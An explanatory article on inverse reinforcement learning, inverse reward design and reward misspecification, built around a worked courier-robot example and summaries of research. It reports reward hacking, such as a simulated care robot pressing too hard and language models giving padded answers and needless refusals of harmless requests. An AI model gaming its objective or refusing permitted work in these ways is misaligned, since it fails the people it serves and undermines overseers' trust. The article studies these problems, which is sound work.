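# Inverse reward design and learning from human feedback: inferring an objective or constraint that nobody wrote down

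## Why an objective may have to be inferred

Inverse reward design and learning from human feedback are among the methods for working out what an artificial agent should do when nobody has written it down in full. Most of these methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical score called the reward. Computer games come with a score, but robotics, dialogue and driving do not. In those fields, designers often use a proxy, according to Stanford CS 224R's lecture slides *Learning Rewards*.

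The *specification* is the full statement of what an agent should achieve and avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *true reward* is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. The *proxy reward* is the one the designer writes, and the only one the agent receives.

### What a written objective leaves out

A reward neither adds nor subtracts points for things its designer did not think of. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Nothing in the reward concerns the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. A penalty for broken vases fixes that one case, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and listing every such disruption in advance may not be feasible. Leaving a variable out of an objective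 amounts to declaring indifference to it, so an agent may cause a great deal of damage for a very small gain on the task.

A high score may not reveal that an objective has left something out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, enough to cause severe pain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them about systems that met the stated objective but missed the intended one. In its simplest illustration, a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores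 well on a proxy or learned reward but badly on the true one.

The weights are also hard to set. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. Nine papers gave enough detail to compare a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions give the trip with the crash a higher score. All nine would also allow more crashes per kilometre than drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers are roughly estimated to have, though one was from a racing game, for which that standard is hardly fair.

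Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract and argue that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than a result of careless drafting. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people cannot routinely write complete contracts, which would settle what happens in every state of the world. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't settle what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People cannot foresee every contingency, drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes effort, and courts cannot verify some conditions. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects, run short of engineering time, and care about some things that nobody yet knows how to turn into a working reward. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*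 (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete reward would have to be correct for every pair of input and output.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. A buyer doesn't expect to pay for rotten peas, for example, even if the contract never mentions their condition. A reward function has no implied terms, so an agent optimises it as written.

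Designers often correct a faulty objective by trial and error, but this repairs only the faults that show up in testing. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward described adjusting it until the trained car drove satisfactorily. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes trial and error as common practice among experts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) acknowledges that most reported cases of reward hacking are benign and that modifying the objective typically resolves them. However, Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned in one setting may later be used in others, where its effects are unknown.

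Marklund and colleagues also give a more general argument based on information. Suppose the designer sends the agent a message of *k* bits about the true reward. Any objective the agent builds from that message contains at most *k* bits of information about the true reward. Under the conditions they set out, a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent needs an impractically large number of bits. Their result covers objectives learned from data as well as hand-written ones, so an inferred objective is still subject to the bound. At best, inference makes it easier for people to supply the bits.

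Lists of rules have a similar problem. Askell and Carlsmith discuss it in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They write that clear rules are transparent and predictable and make violations easier to identify, but that rules often miss cases their writers did not foresee, and that sticking to a rule can backfire when doing so defeats its purpose.

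### A hidden specification and some evidence

People who cannot write down a specification can usually give evidence about it. They can do the task themselves or say which of two attempts they prefer. Every method for inferring an objective assumes a hidden specification and needs both evidence about it and a model of how that evidence arose.

The model is easy to overlook, and it does much of the work. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a person who switches a robot off. Taken by itself, this only stops the robot. It becomes evidence about the true reward once the learner treats it as a choice: the person could have left the robot running and did not, so standing still was probably better than whatever the robot was about to do. In Bayesian form,

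P(r | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | r) × P(r).

Here P(r) is the prior, which is how plausible each candidate reward r was before the evidence, and P(evidence | r) is the model of how the evidence arose. Some methods estimate the whole distribution on the left, while others find only the single reward that fits best.

### The courier robot

In an invented example, a courier robot carries parcels across a yard of square cells. Its true reward is −1 for every step, a further −2 for every grass cell it enters and a further −10 for every wet cell. The designer tests the robot in a dry training yard and then deploys it in another yard, where some cells are wet. The proxy reward has the right penalties for steps and grass but none for wet cells.

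| Yard | Route | Steps | Grass cells | Wet cells | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Training | B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Deployment | C | 4 | 0 | 2 | −24 | −4 |
| Deployment | D | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In the training yard, the proxy gives both routes their true totals, so the robot correctly takes route A. In the deployment yard, the proxy scores C at −4 and D at −8, so the robot takes C, even though C's true total is −24 and D's is −8. Testing in the training yard could not have exposed this mistake. The example resembles one in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), in which a designer who has only grass and dirt in mind builds a robot that later encounters lava.

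The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the cells where the robot can be), a set of actions (the moves), transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. One run under a policy produces a *trajectory* ξ, the sequence of states and actions, and the *return* R(ξ) is the sum of the rewards along it. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Many papers also discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1, but the courier example does not.

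Much of the work on inferred rewards assumes that the return is *linear*:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ).

The feature vector φ(ξ) describes the trajectory ξ, and the weight vector w gives the reward per unit of each feature. For the courier, φ counts steps, grass cells and wet cells. Route C has φ = (4, 0, 2) and the true weights are w = (−1, −2, −10), so its true reward is −4 − 20 = −24. The proxy weights are (−1, −2, 0), with no penalty for wet cells.

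Linear rewards keep the computation manageable, and a designer can put any nonlinearity into the features. But learning the weights cannot make up for a feature that nobody measured. If φ counted only steps and grass, routes C and D would be (4, 0) and (8, 0), and every weight vector that penalises steps would favour C.

A *constrained MDP* keeps some requirements out of the reward and expresses them as a limit on cost. Each step has a cost of zero or more, and C(ξ) is the total cost of a trajectory ξ. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as maximising E[R(ξ)] subject to E[C(ξ)] ≤ κ, where κ is the highest expected total cost allowed. The courier's designer could assign a cost of 1 to each wet cell and set κ = 0, which rules out route C however short it is. If the reward instead included a penalty of 10 per wet cell, a dry detour of 25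 steps would be worse than route C, and the best policy would go through the water.

The threshold applies to an average. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that this is weaker than a rule that must hold at every step. With κ = 0.5, a courier that takes route C on one run in four stays within the limit, since a quarter of 2 is 0.5, but it still crosses the wet floor on those runs.

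### Boltzmann-rational choice

People make mistakes, so a model of how they produce evidence has to leave room for some. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). For a choice among routes,

P(ξᵢ) = exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β R(ξⱼ)).

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option ever more reliably. Take someone who has the courier's true reward in mind and chooses between routes A and B, with β = 1:

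P(A) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

This person takes the better route about seven times in eight. The two returns affect this probability only through their difference, which is 2 here. With β = 0.5 the probability falls to 0.73, and with β = 3 it rises above 0.99. Doubling every weight in w would have the same effect as doubling β, but would not change the ranking of routes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the formula for choices between two options is also known as the Bradley–Terry model.

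The formula also lets a learner infer the reward from a person's choice. Suppose the learner is unsure whether the grass penalty is −2 or zero. With no penalty, route B would return −4, and the person would pick A with probability 0.12 instead of 0.88. Observing one choice of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the grass penalty by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. It doesn't change the odds on any wet-floor penalty, because neither route has a wet cell.

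Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's average return falls short of the best available by ε. Many patterns of choice fit that fact. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the greatest entropy, which means it adds no further assumption. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. In the training yard, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.24 per trip.

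The model has known weaknesses that carry over to whatever a learner infers with it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that it obeys Luce's choice axiom, which means that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what other options are available. If the training yard gains a second dry six-step route that differs from A only in passing a shed on the other side, the predicted share of B drops from 12% to 6%, though a person choosing between dry ground and grass would hardly behave differently. People who demonstrate a task don't list the alternatives, so the learner has to assume a set of them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

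The value of β is a guess too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as the standard approach. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful. For example, at β = 10 the model gives the courier's route B a probability of about two in a billion, so one careless trip across the lawn would look like overwhelming evidence that grass is harmless.

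Systematic error is harder to deal with than random error, which tends to average out over many observations. If a person always walks the familiar way out of habit, observing them more won't remove the error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behavior when their reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behavior.

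### Four kinds of evidence

The main methods differ in the evidence they take in and in what they put out.

- Demonstrations: a person steers the courier along route A. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) outputs a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, that would account for the behaviour. Constraint inference usually takes the demonstrator's reward as known and outputs what the demonstrator avoids.
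- A proxy reward: the designer hands over the weights (−1, −2, 0) together with the training yard for which they were written. Inverse reward design (IRD) outputs a distribution over true rewards.
- Comparisons: a person looks at routes C and D and prefers D. The output is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how good a person would judge a behaviour to be.
- Trajectory labels: a person marks route C unacceptable and route D acceptable, one bit for each. The output is a safety classifier, which predicts whether a new trajectory is acceptable.

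## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They could still show someone how to drive, and inverse reinforcement learning starts from such demonstrations. The learner has an MDP without its reward function, plus trajectories from a person who does the task (the demonstrator).

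A learner with the right reward can work out a new policy whenever the surroundings change. Copying the person's actions directly is also possible, but traffic differs on every drive, so a recorded sequence of steering movements is of little use on the next one.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the easiest case, in which the demonstrator acts optimally and the learner knows the whole policy. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let the vector r list the reward for each state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows policy π, and P_a the matrix for always taking action a. The vector V of expected returns from each state then satisfies V = r + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r.

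Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition from the definition of an optimal policy. No single change of action may improve on π. The reward of the current state is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels, and only the states that follow matter:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each row corresponds to one state and gives, up to a factor of γ, the loss from taking action a there once and then returning to π.

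These conditions are easy to satisfy. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) points out that r = 0 always satisfies them, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. To choose among the rewards that satisfy the conditions, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. Their linear programme maximises the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the next best in each state, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards. This selects a reward, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for it over the others.

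More data does not help much in identifying the demonstrator's reward. Komanduru and Honorio study a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. If some reward makes the demonstrated policy better than the alternatives by a clear margin, on the order of n² log(nk) samples, for n states and k actions, are enough to guarantee that the learner finds a reward under which the policy is optimal. That reward may not be the one the demonstrator had.

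The courier example shows that many rewards can fit the same demonstration. A person steers the courier along route A in the training yard, and the learner knows that the step weight is −1 but doesn't know the grass weight, g. Route A returns −6 and route B returns −4 + 2g, so A is optimal exactly when g ≤ −1. The true weight of −2 satisfies this condition, but so do −1.5 and −50. As before, the demonstration doesn't constrain the wet-floor weight at all.

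If the learner does not know the step weight either, the only condition is that a step must be worth at least as much as a grass cell. The all-zero reward meets this condition, and so does a reward of +1 per step and 0 for grass, which would fit someone who enjoys long walks.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use the term *feasible set* for all rewards that pass, and note that this set is infinite no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping, for example, moves reward around within a task without changing which policies are optimal. But the unresolved wet-floor weight matters because it determines what the courier does in the next yard.

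### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right reward and asked only for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. They assume a linear reward and define the *feature expectations* of a policy,

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)],

which is the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. The expected return is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, the two expected returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector whose entries add up to at most 1 in absolute value. The true weights are among these, so the learner doesn't need to know which they are.

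Their algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Some mixture of the policies on the list then comes within ε of the demonstrator. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed both grow roughly as k log k for k features, and as 1/ε² as ε shrinks. The weights found in each round are provisional, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

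Route A has feature counts (6, 0, 0). In the training yard, a courier that matches these counts does exactly as well as the person, whatever the penalty for a wet cell. This guarantee doesn't hold in the deployment yard, where no route has those counts and the learner has no trustworthy weights for comparing routes C and D.

### Maximum entropy

When a demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of trajectories have the same average feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the greatest entropy, on the grounds that any other would express a preference that the counts do not support. If actions have certain outcomes, the result is

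P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(w·φ) over all trajectories. This is Boltzmann-rational choice among whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. The learner picks the w that makes the m demonstrations most likely, which means maximising

L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(ξᵢ | w).

The gradient of L has a simple form:

∇L(w) = (average feature counts in the demonstrations) − Σ_ξ P(ξ | w) φ(ξ).

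The gradient of L is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts the learner expects under its current weights. If the person collects less of a feature than expected, its weight goes down. At the maximum the two counts are equal, so the learner also matches features in Abbeel and Ng's sense. When each action has a certain outcome, L has no false peaks, so following the gradient finds the best weights. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues never list them. Instead, one pass backwards from the end states gives the probability of each action, and one pass forwards gives the expected number of visits to each state.

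Suppose the person makes 100 trips in the training yard and takes A on 88 of them and B on 12, for an average of 0.24 grass cells per trip. With the step weight fixed at −1 and the grass weight starting at 0, the formula gives B a probability of 0.88 and predicts 1.76 grass cells per trip. The gradient is 0.24 − 1.76 = −1.52, so the grass weight falls. It stops at about −2, the true value, where the predicted average is also 0.24. The learner can recover this value because the person lapsed and took B on 12 trips. If the person had never taken B, the weight would have kept falling without limit. For wet cells, the observed and predicted averages are both 0 throughout, so the gradient is 0 and the weight stays at its initial value.

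Ziebart and colleagues tested the method using GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road type, speed, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing IRL model. The gains over other IRL methods were small but statistically significant. Because the drivers' true reward is unknown, the researchers could check only the predicted routes, not the inferred reward.

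### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that demonstrations usually contain too little information to justify a single answer, and compute a probability for every reward. They apply the Boltzmann model to each action. Write Q*(s, a; r) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

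P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a; r)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; r)),

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, r).

Whether a learner models individual actions or whole trajectories can affect the reward it infers. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others, so what the learner infers can depend on how the map branches.

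The posterior is too complicated to write out, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with a random walk through the space of rewards. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case that returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner with a posterior over rewards minimises its expected loss by following the optimal policy for the posterior mean of the reward. If the courier's prior treats the weights as independent, demonstrations in the dry yard don't change its distribution over the wet-floor weight, so the mean of that weight, h, stays at its prior value. In the deployment yard, route C has a mean return of −4 + 2h and route D one of −8, so the courier takes C whenever h is above −2. With a prior centred on zero, which looks neutral, the courier therefore carries the parcel through the water.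 The wet-floor weight is still uncertain under the posterior, and a more cautious planner could use that uncertainty.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Every method so far assumes something about how well the person acts. Lazzati and colleagues observe that Ng and Russell take the demonstrator to be optimal, that Ramachandran and Amir assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and that others only bound how far the person falls short of optimal. These assumptions lead to different inferred rewards from the same behaviour. A learner would not need such an assumption if it could work out both a person's goals and their failings by watching for long enough.

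Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it cannot. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and blunders. An observer sees only what comes out, and very different pairs produce the same behaviour. Three of them are degenerate:

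- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward that pays for doing whatever the person in fact does;
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst option, with that same reward negated;
- a planner that ignores its reward and produces the person's behaviour regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere.

Someone who walks around a lawn may be avoiding grass, may love grass but always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing at all. All three explanations predict the same behavior in every yard the person could enter, so further observation cannot show which is correct.

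Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between rival ones, makes the problem worse here. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program for a pair, any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and the degenerate pairs contain hardly anything else. Each is therefore within a small constant of the simplest explanation possible. The pair we would regard as true must also distinguish wants from biases, so it is likely to be longer.

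One reply is that a learner doesn't need a full theory of human error, only a few assumptions that most people would grant. Lazzati and colleagues analyse one candidate, which is that the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by at most some amount U. With a step weight of −1 and U = 1, the choice of route A still implies that g ≤ −0.5, so the learner can still infer that grass is bad. At U = 2 the bound reaches zero, and the choice no longer rules out indifference to grass. With U = 1, the assumption also rules out a demonstrator who loves grass but acts to minimise their own reward. Negating the courier's true reward pays +1 per step and +2 per grass cell, and under that reward A falls 2 short of B, which is more than U allows. The assumption doesn't exclude the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, but the known step weight does.

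This seems right but incomplete, and it is compatible with the theorem. Assumptions like these come from what we already know about people and could not be inferred from behaviour alone. We still need to establish whether they are accurate enough.

In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for a simple model to capture fully, so in practice the learner's model will be wrong. They work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the learner infers the wrong reward.

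Even a small error in the learner's model of the person can shift a weight. In the 100 trips above, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1 infers a grass weight of −3 instead of −2. A wrong assumption about what the person knows can cause a larger error. Suppose someone walks route C in the deployment yard because they haven't noticed that the floor is wet. A learner that assumes they are optimal and well informed infers that −4 + 2h ≥ −8, where h is now the wet-floor weight itself. It concludes that h is at least −2, when the true weight is −10.

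### When the person is teaching

The methods above assume that the demonstrator acts as if no learner were watching, but often the person knows that the learner is there. Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot can earn more by learning what the reward is, so the person has a reason to act informatively as well as efficiently.

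In the training yard, a person who only wants to deliver a parcel takes route A, which is six steps. A teacher might instead walk up to the edge of the lawn, stop, turn back and go round, taking two extra steps to show more clearly that the grass matters. No grass weight makes this path optimal, so a learner that expects optimal deliveries cannot explain it, and one that uses the Boltzmann model will attribute the extra steps to random error. A learner that models the person as a teacher can treat the walk to the lawn as deliberate evidence about the grass. However, such a learner can also mistake ordinary work for teaching.

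Teachers can also choose where to demonstrate. Suppose the direct route through a yard crosses two wet cells, and a dry detour adds 18 steps. Someone with the courier's true reward takes the detour, because the wet cells would lower the reward by 20 and the extra steps lower it by only 18. This choice shows that the wet-floor weight is at most −9. If the detour adds 22 steps, the same person crosses the wet cells, so the weight must be at least −11. Together, the two demonstrations place the weight between −11 and −9, which no number of demonstrations in the dry yard could do.

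### Choosing which demonstration to ask for

In *active* IRL, the learner chooses which demonstrations to ask for. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) starts from a Bayesian posterior and lets the learner pick the state from which the person demonstrates next. The goal is a policy that is *probably approximately correct*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior, its expected return is within ε of the best. For every state and action, the learner tracks whether its current choice is correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with that action, and it asks for the demonstration it expects to be most informative about this.

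Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of demonstrations is finite, even though the demonstrator makes Boltzmann-style errors. They say this is the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy expert. The bound is of little use as a practical estimate. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to more than a trillion demonstrations.

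The methods did far better than that in experiments. Bajgar and colleagues used small simulated grids and ran each setting with 16 random seeds. On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting points, a version that gives more weight to states the learner often visits reached a policy with no loss within 50 queries, each for one action. Another grid had a "jail" that the agent can never leave and where every action is equally good. An earlier method, which queries states where the person's action is hard to predict, queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful. The new methods found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. On 8 × 8 grids with many starting points, one older method roughly matched them.

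The experimenters set the reward in each grid and used it as the ground truth. The demonstrator was a program that followed the Boltzmann formula, with a β that the learner knew. The results therefore show how much careful questioning can help when the model of the demonstrator is exactly right, but not how much it would help with human demonstrators.

### Language models as demonstrators

Researchers have recently applied IRL to language models to find out what objective they learned in training. Developers train many of these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from people's judgements scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Outsiders can usually see the answers but not the reward, but in an experiment, researchers can train a model on a known reward and check whether IRL recovers it.

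Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, trained four small models (at most 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. A publicly available toxicity classifier supplied the reward and served as ground truth. For each prompt, they collected one completion from before this training and one from after it, and treated the later one as preferred. Each model family supplied 20,000 such pairs. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to all pairs equally. Their *failure-aware* version adds a second component that focuses on pairs the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost the same, and requires a clearer difference between the two completions' scores.

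They then trained a fresh copy of an original model on each recovered reward. About 6% of its output was toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the ordinary one and 4% with the classifier itself. Patel and colleagues also measured how far each reward was from the classifier's scores, after removing differences of scale and offset. The failure-aware version that best distinguished the two kinds of completion had a distance of 0.82, worse than the 0.69 and 0.71 of the two ordinary methods, although they write that it had the lowest. Only versions that used the true toxicity labels to find failures came closer than the ordinary methods, at 0.63 and 0.67. They also prove that the additional constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but the rewards in a smaller set are not necessarily closer to the true one.

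Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and build on maximum-entropy IRL. RLHF normally penalises a model for drifting away from its earlier version. The ideal result of such training gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

π_after(y | x) ∝ π_before(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/c),

where c is the strength of the penalty. To recover R, they train a network on sets of five answers, one from the later model and four from the earlier, and reward it for picking out the later one. The quantities that are hard to compute cancel, so the method needs only samples from the two models.

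Beigi and colleagues used five existing reward models, one at a time, as ground truth. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the originals did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Only the best of the five reached 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives that figure as the minimum for all of them. The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the original models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference. In a head-to-head test, training directly on the pairs, without a separate reward, came slightly closer to 50% than training on a recovered reward did (49.6% against 48.1%).

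An advantage of a separate reward is that researchers can examine its parts. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into many small features and looked for those unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, such as padded answers or needless refusals. Penalising these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. Finding the features took about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so the method is less useful against kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

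Language models trained in this way are convenient demonstrators because the formula that Beigi and colleagues assume describes the ideal outcome of the training they used. No comparable formula is known to describe people. The ground truth in both studies was also a proxy reward. An auditor who recovers it learns what the training encouraged, including its mistakes, but would need other evidence to say what the developers wanted.

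IRL can also supply the reward used to train a model. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations to learn a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm. They then train a language model with these reward models, making larger adjustments for harder tasks. They report better safety than every method they compared it with, and no loss of usefulness.

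## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular environments in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based inverse reward design (IRD) on this observation in 2017. A robot using IRD treats the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about the true reward rather than its definition, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment the designer wrote the proxy for.

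The courier robot's designer gave wet cells a weight of 0 but tested the robot only in a dry yard, so a robot using inverse reward design does not treat the zero as evidence that water is harmless.

People draw similar inferences in conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the reward designer to the speaker, since in both cases the listener has to consider what else the person could have said.

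### From a proxy to a posterior

Write M̃ for the training environment, which is an MDP without its reward. The designer has true weights w* in mind and picks proxy weights w̃, expecting a robot to optimise them in M̃. The designer wants the resulting behaviour to score well by w*. In the inverse problem, the robot has to infer w* from five things:

- the space of possible true rewards;
- the training environment;
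- the set of proxies that the designer could have written;
- a model of how a robot would behave in training under each proxy;
- the proxy that the designer did write.

The central assumption is that designers are more likely to write a given proxy reward the better the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the training environment. The proxy's weights need not resemble the true ones, and the assumption does not cover behaviour in other environments.

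Let φ̃ be the average feature counts that a robot with proxy w̃ collects in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the designer expects the robot to choose trajectories by the Boltzmann formula, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The average true return of this behaviour is w*·φ̃. The designer is Boltzmann-rational too, but chooses among proxies:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z̃(w*).

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The normalising constant Z̃(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies the designer could have written, where φ stands for the feature counts that each proxy produces. Bayes' rule then gives

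P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w).

The proxy's weights affect this posterior only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in training. Two proxies that produce the same training behaviour therefore give the same posterior over the true reward.

For the courier, suppose that β = 1 and that the designer had only two proxies to choose from, with grass weights of −2 and 0. In the training yard, a Boltzmann-rational robot takes route A on 88% of trips under the −2 proxy and on 12% under the 0 proxy.

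| Grass weight in the proxy | Mean steps | Mean grass cells | True return if grass is worth −2 | True return if grass is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.76 | 0.24 | −6.24 | −5.76 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 1.76 | −7.76 | −4.24 |

The designer wrote −2. If that is also the true weight, the model gives this choice a probability of e^−6.24 / (e^−6.24 + e^−7.76) ≈ 0.82. If grass is really harmless, the probability is e^−5.76 / (e^−5.76 + e^−4.24) ≈ 0.18. The proxy therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the grass penalty by about 4.6.

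The robot never crosses a wet cell in training under either proxy, so the formula always multiplies the wet-floor weight by zero. If weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely before the designer wrote anything, they are equally likely afterwards.

### Why the normalising constant is expensive

The numerators alone give the wrong answer about grass. They are e^−6.24 with the grass penalty and e^−5.76 without it, which favours the hypothesis that grass is harmless, because any trip scores higher under a reward with fewer penalties. Dividing by Z̃ corrects for this by comparing the proxy with what the designer could have achieved by writing a different reward.

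With two proxies the comparison is easy, but a designer who can set each weight to any number has infinitely many proxies to choose from, and Z̃ becomes an integral over them. Each point in that integral requires solving a separate planning problem, because the only way to find a proxy's feature counts is to work out how a robot would act on it. Z̃ also differs for each candidate true reward. Statisticians call this kind of posterior *doubly intractable*. Standard sampling methods avoid computing the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1, but they still require computing Z̃, the constant inside the likelihood.

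The same difficulty arises when robots learn from demonstrations, where the constant is computed over all the trajectories a person could have shown. Hoegerman and Losey (2023) prove in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* that a learner with linear rewards and weight vectors of length 1 can ignore the constant only if the feature vectors of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. Few real tasks meet this condition. In their example, a robot learns the angle at which to carry a cup. If it leaves out the constant and assumes a highly rational teacher, it always learns to hold the cup vertically, even when the person wants it horizontal.

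Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each of them, and adds up the results in place of the full integral. They found that it helped to include the candidate true reward among the sampled proxies. The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / (Σ_ξ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β.

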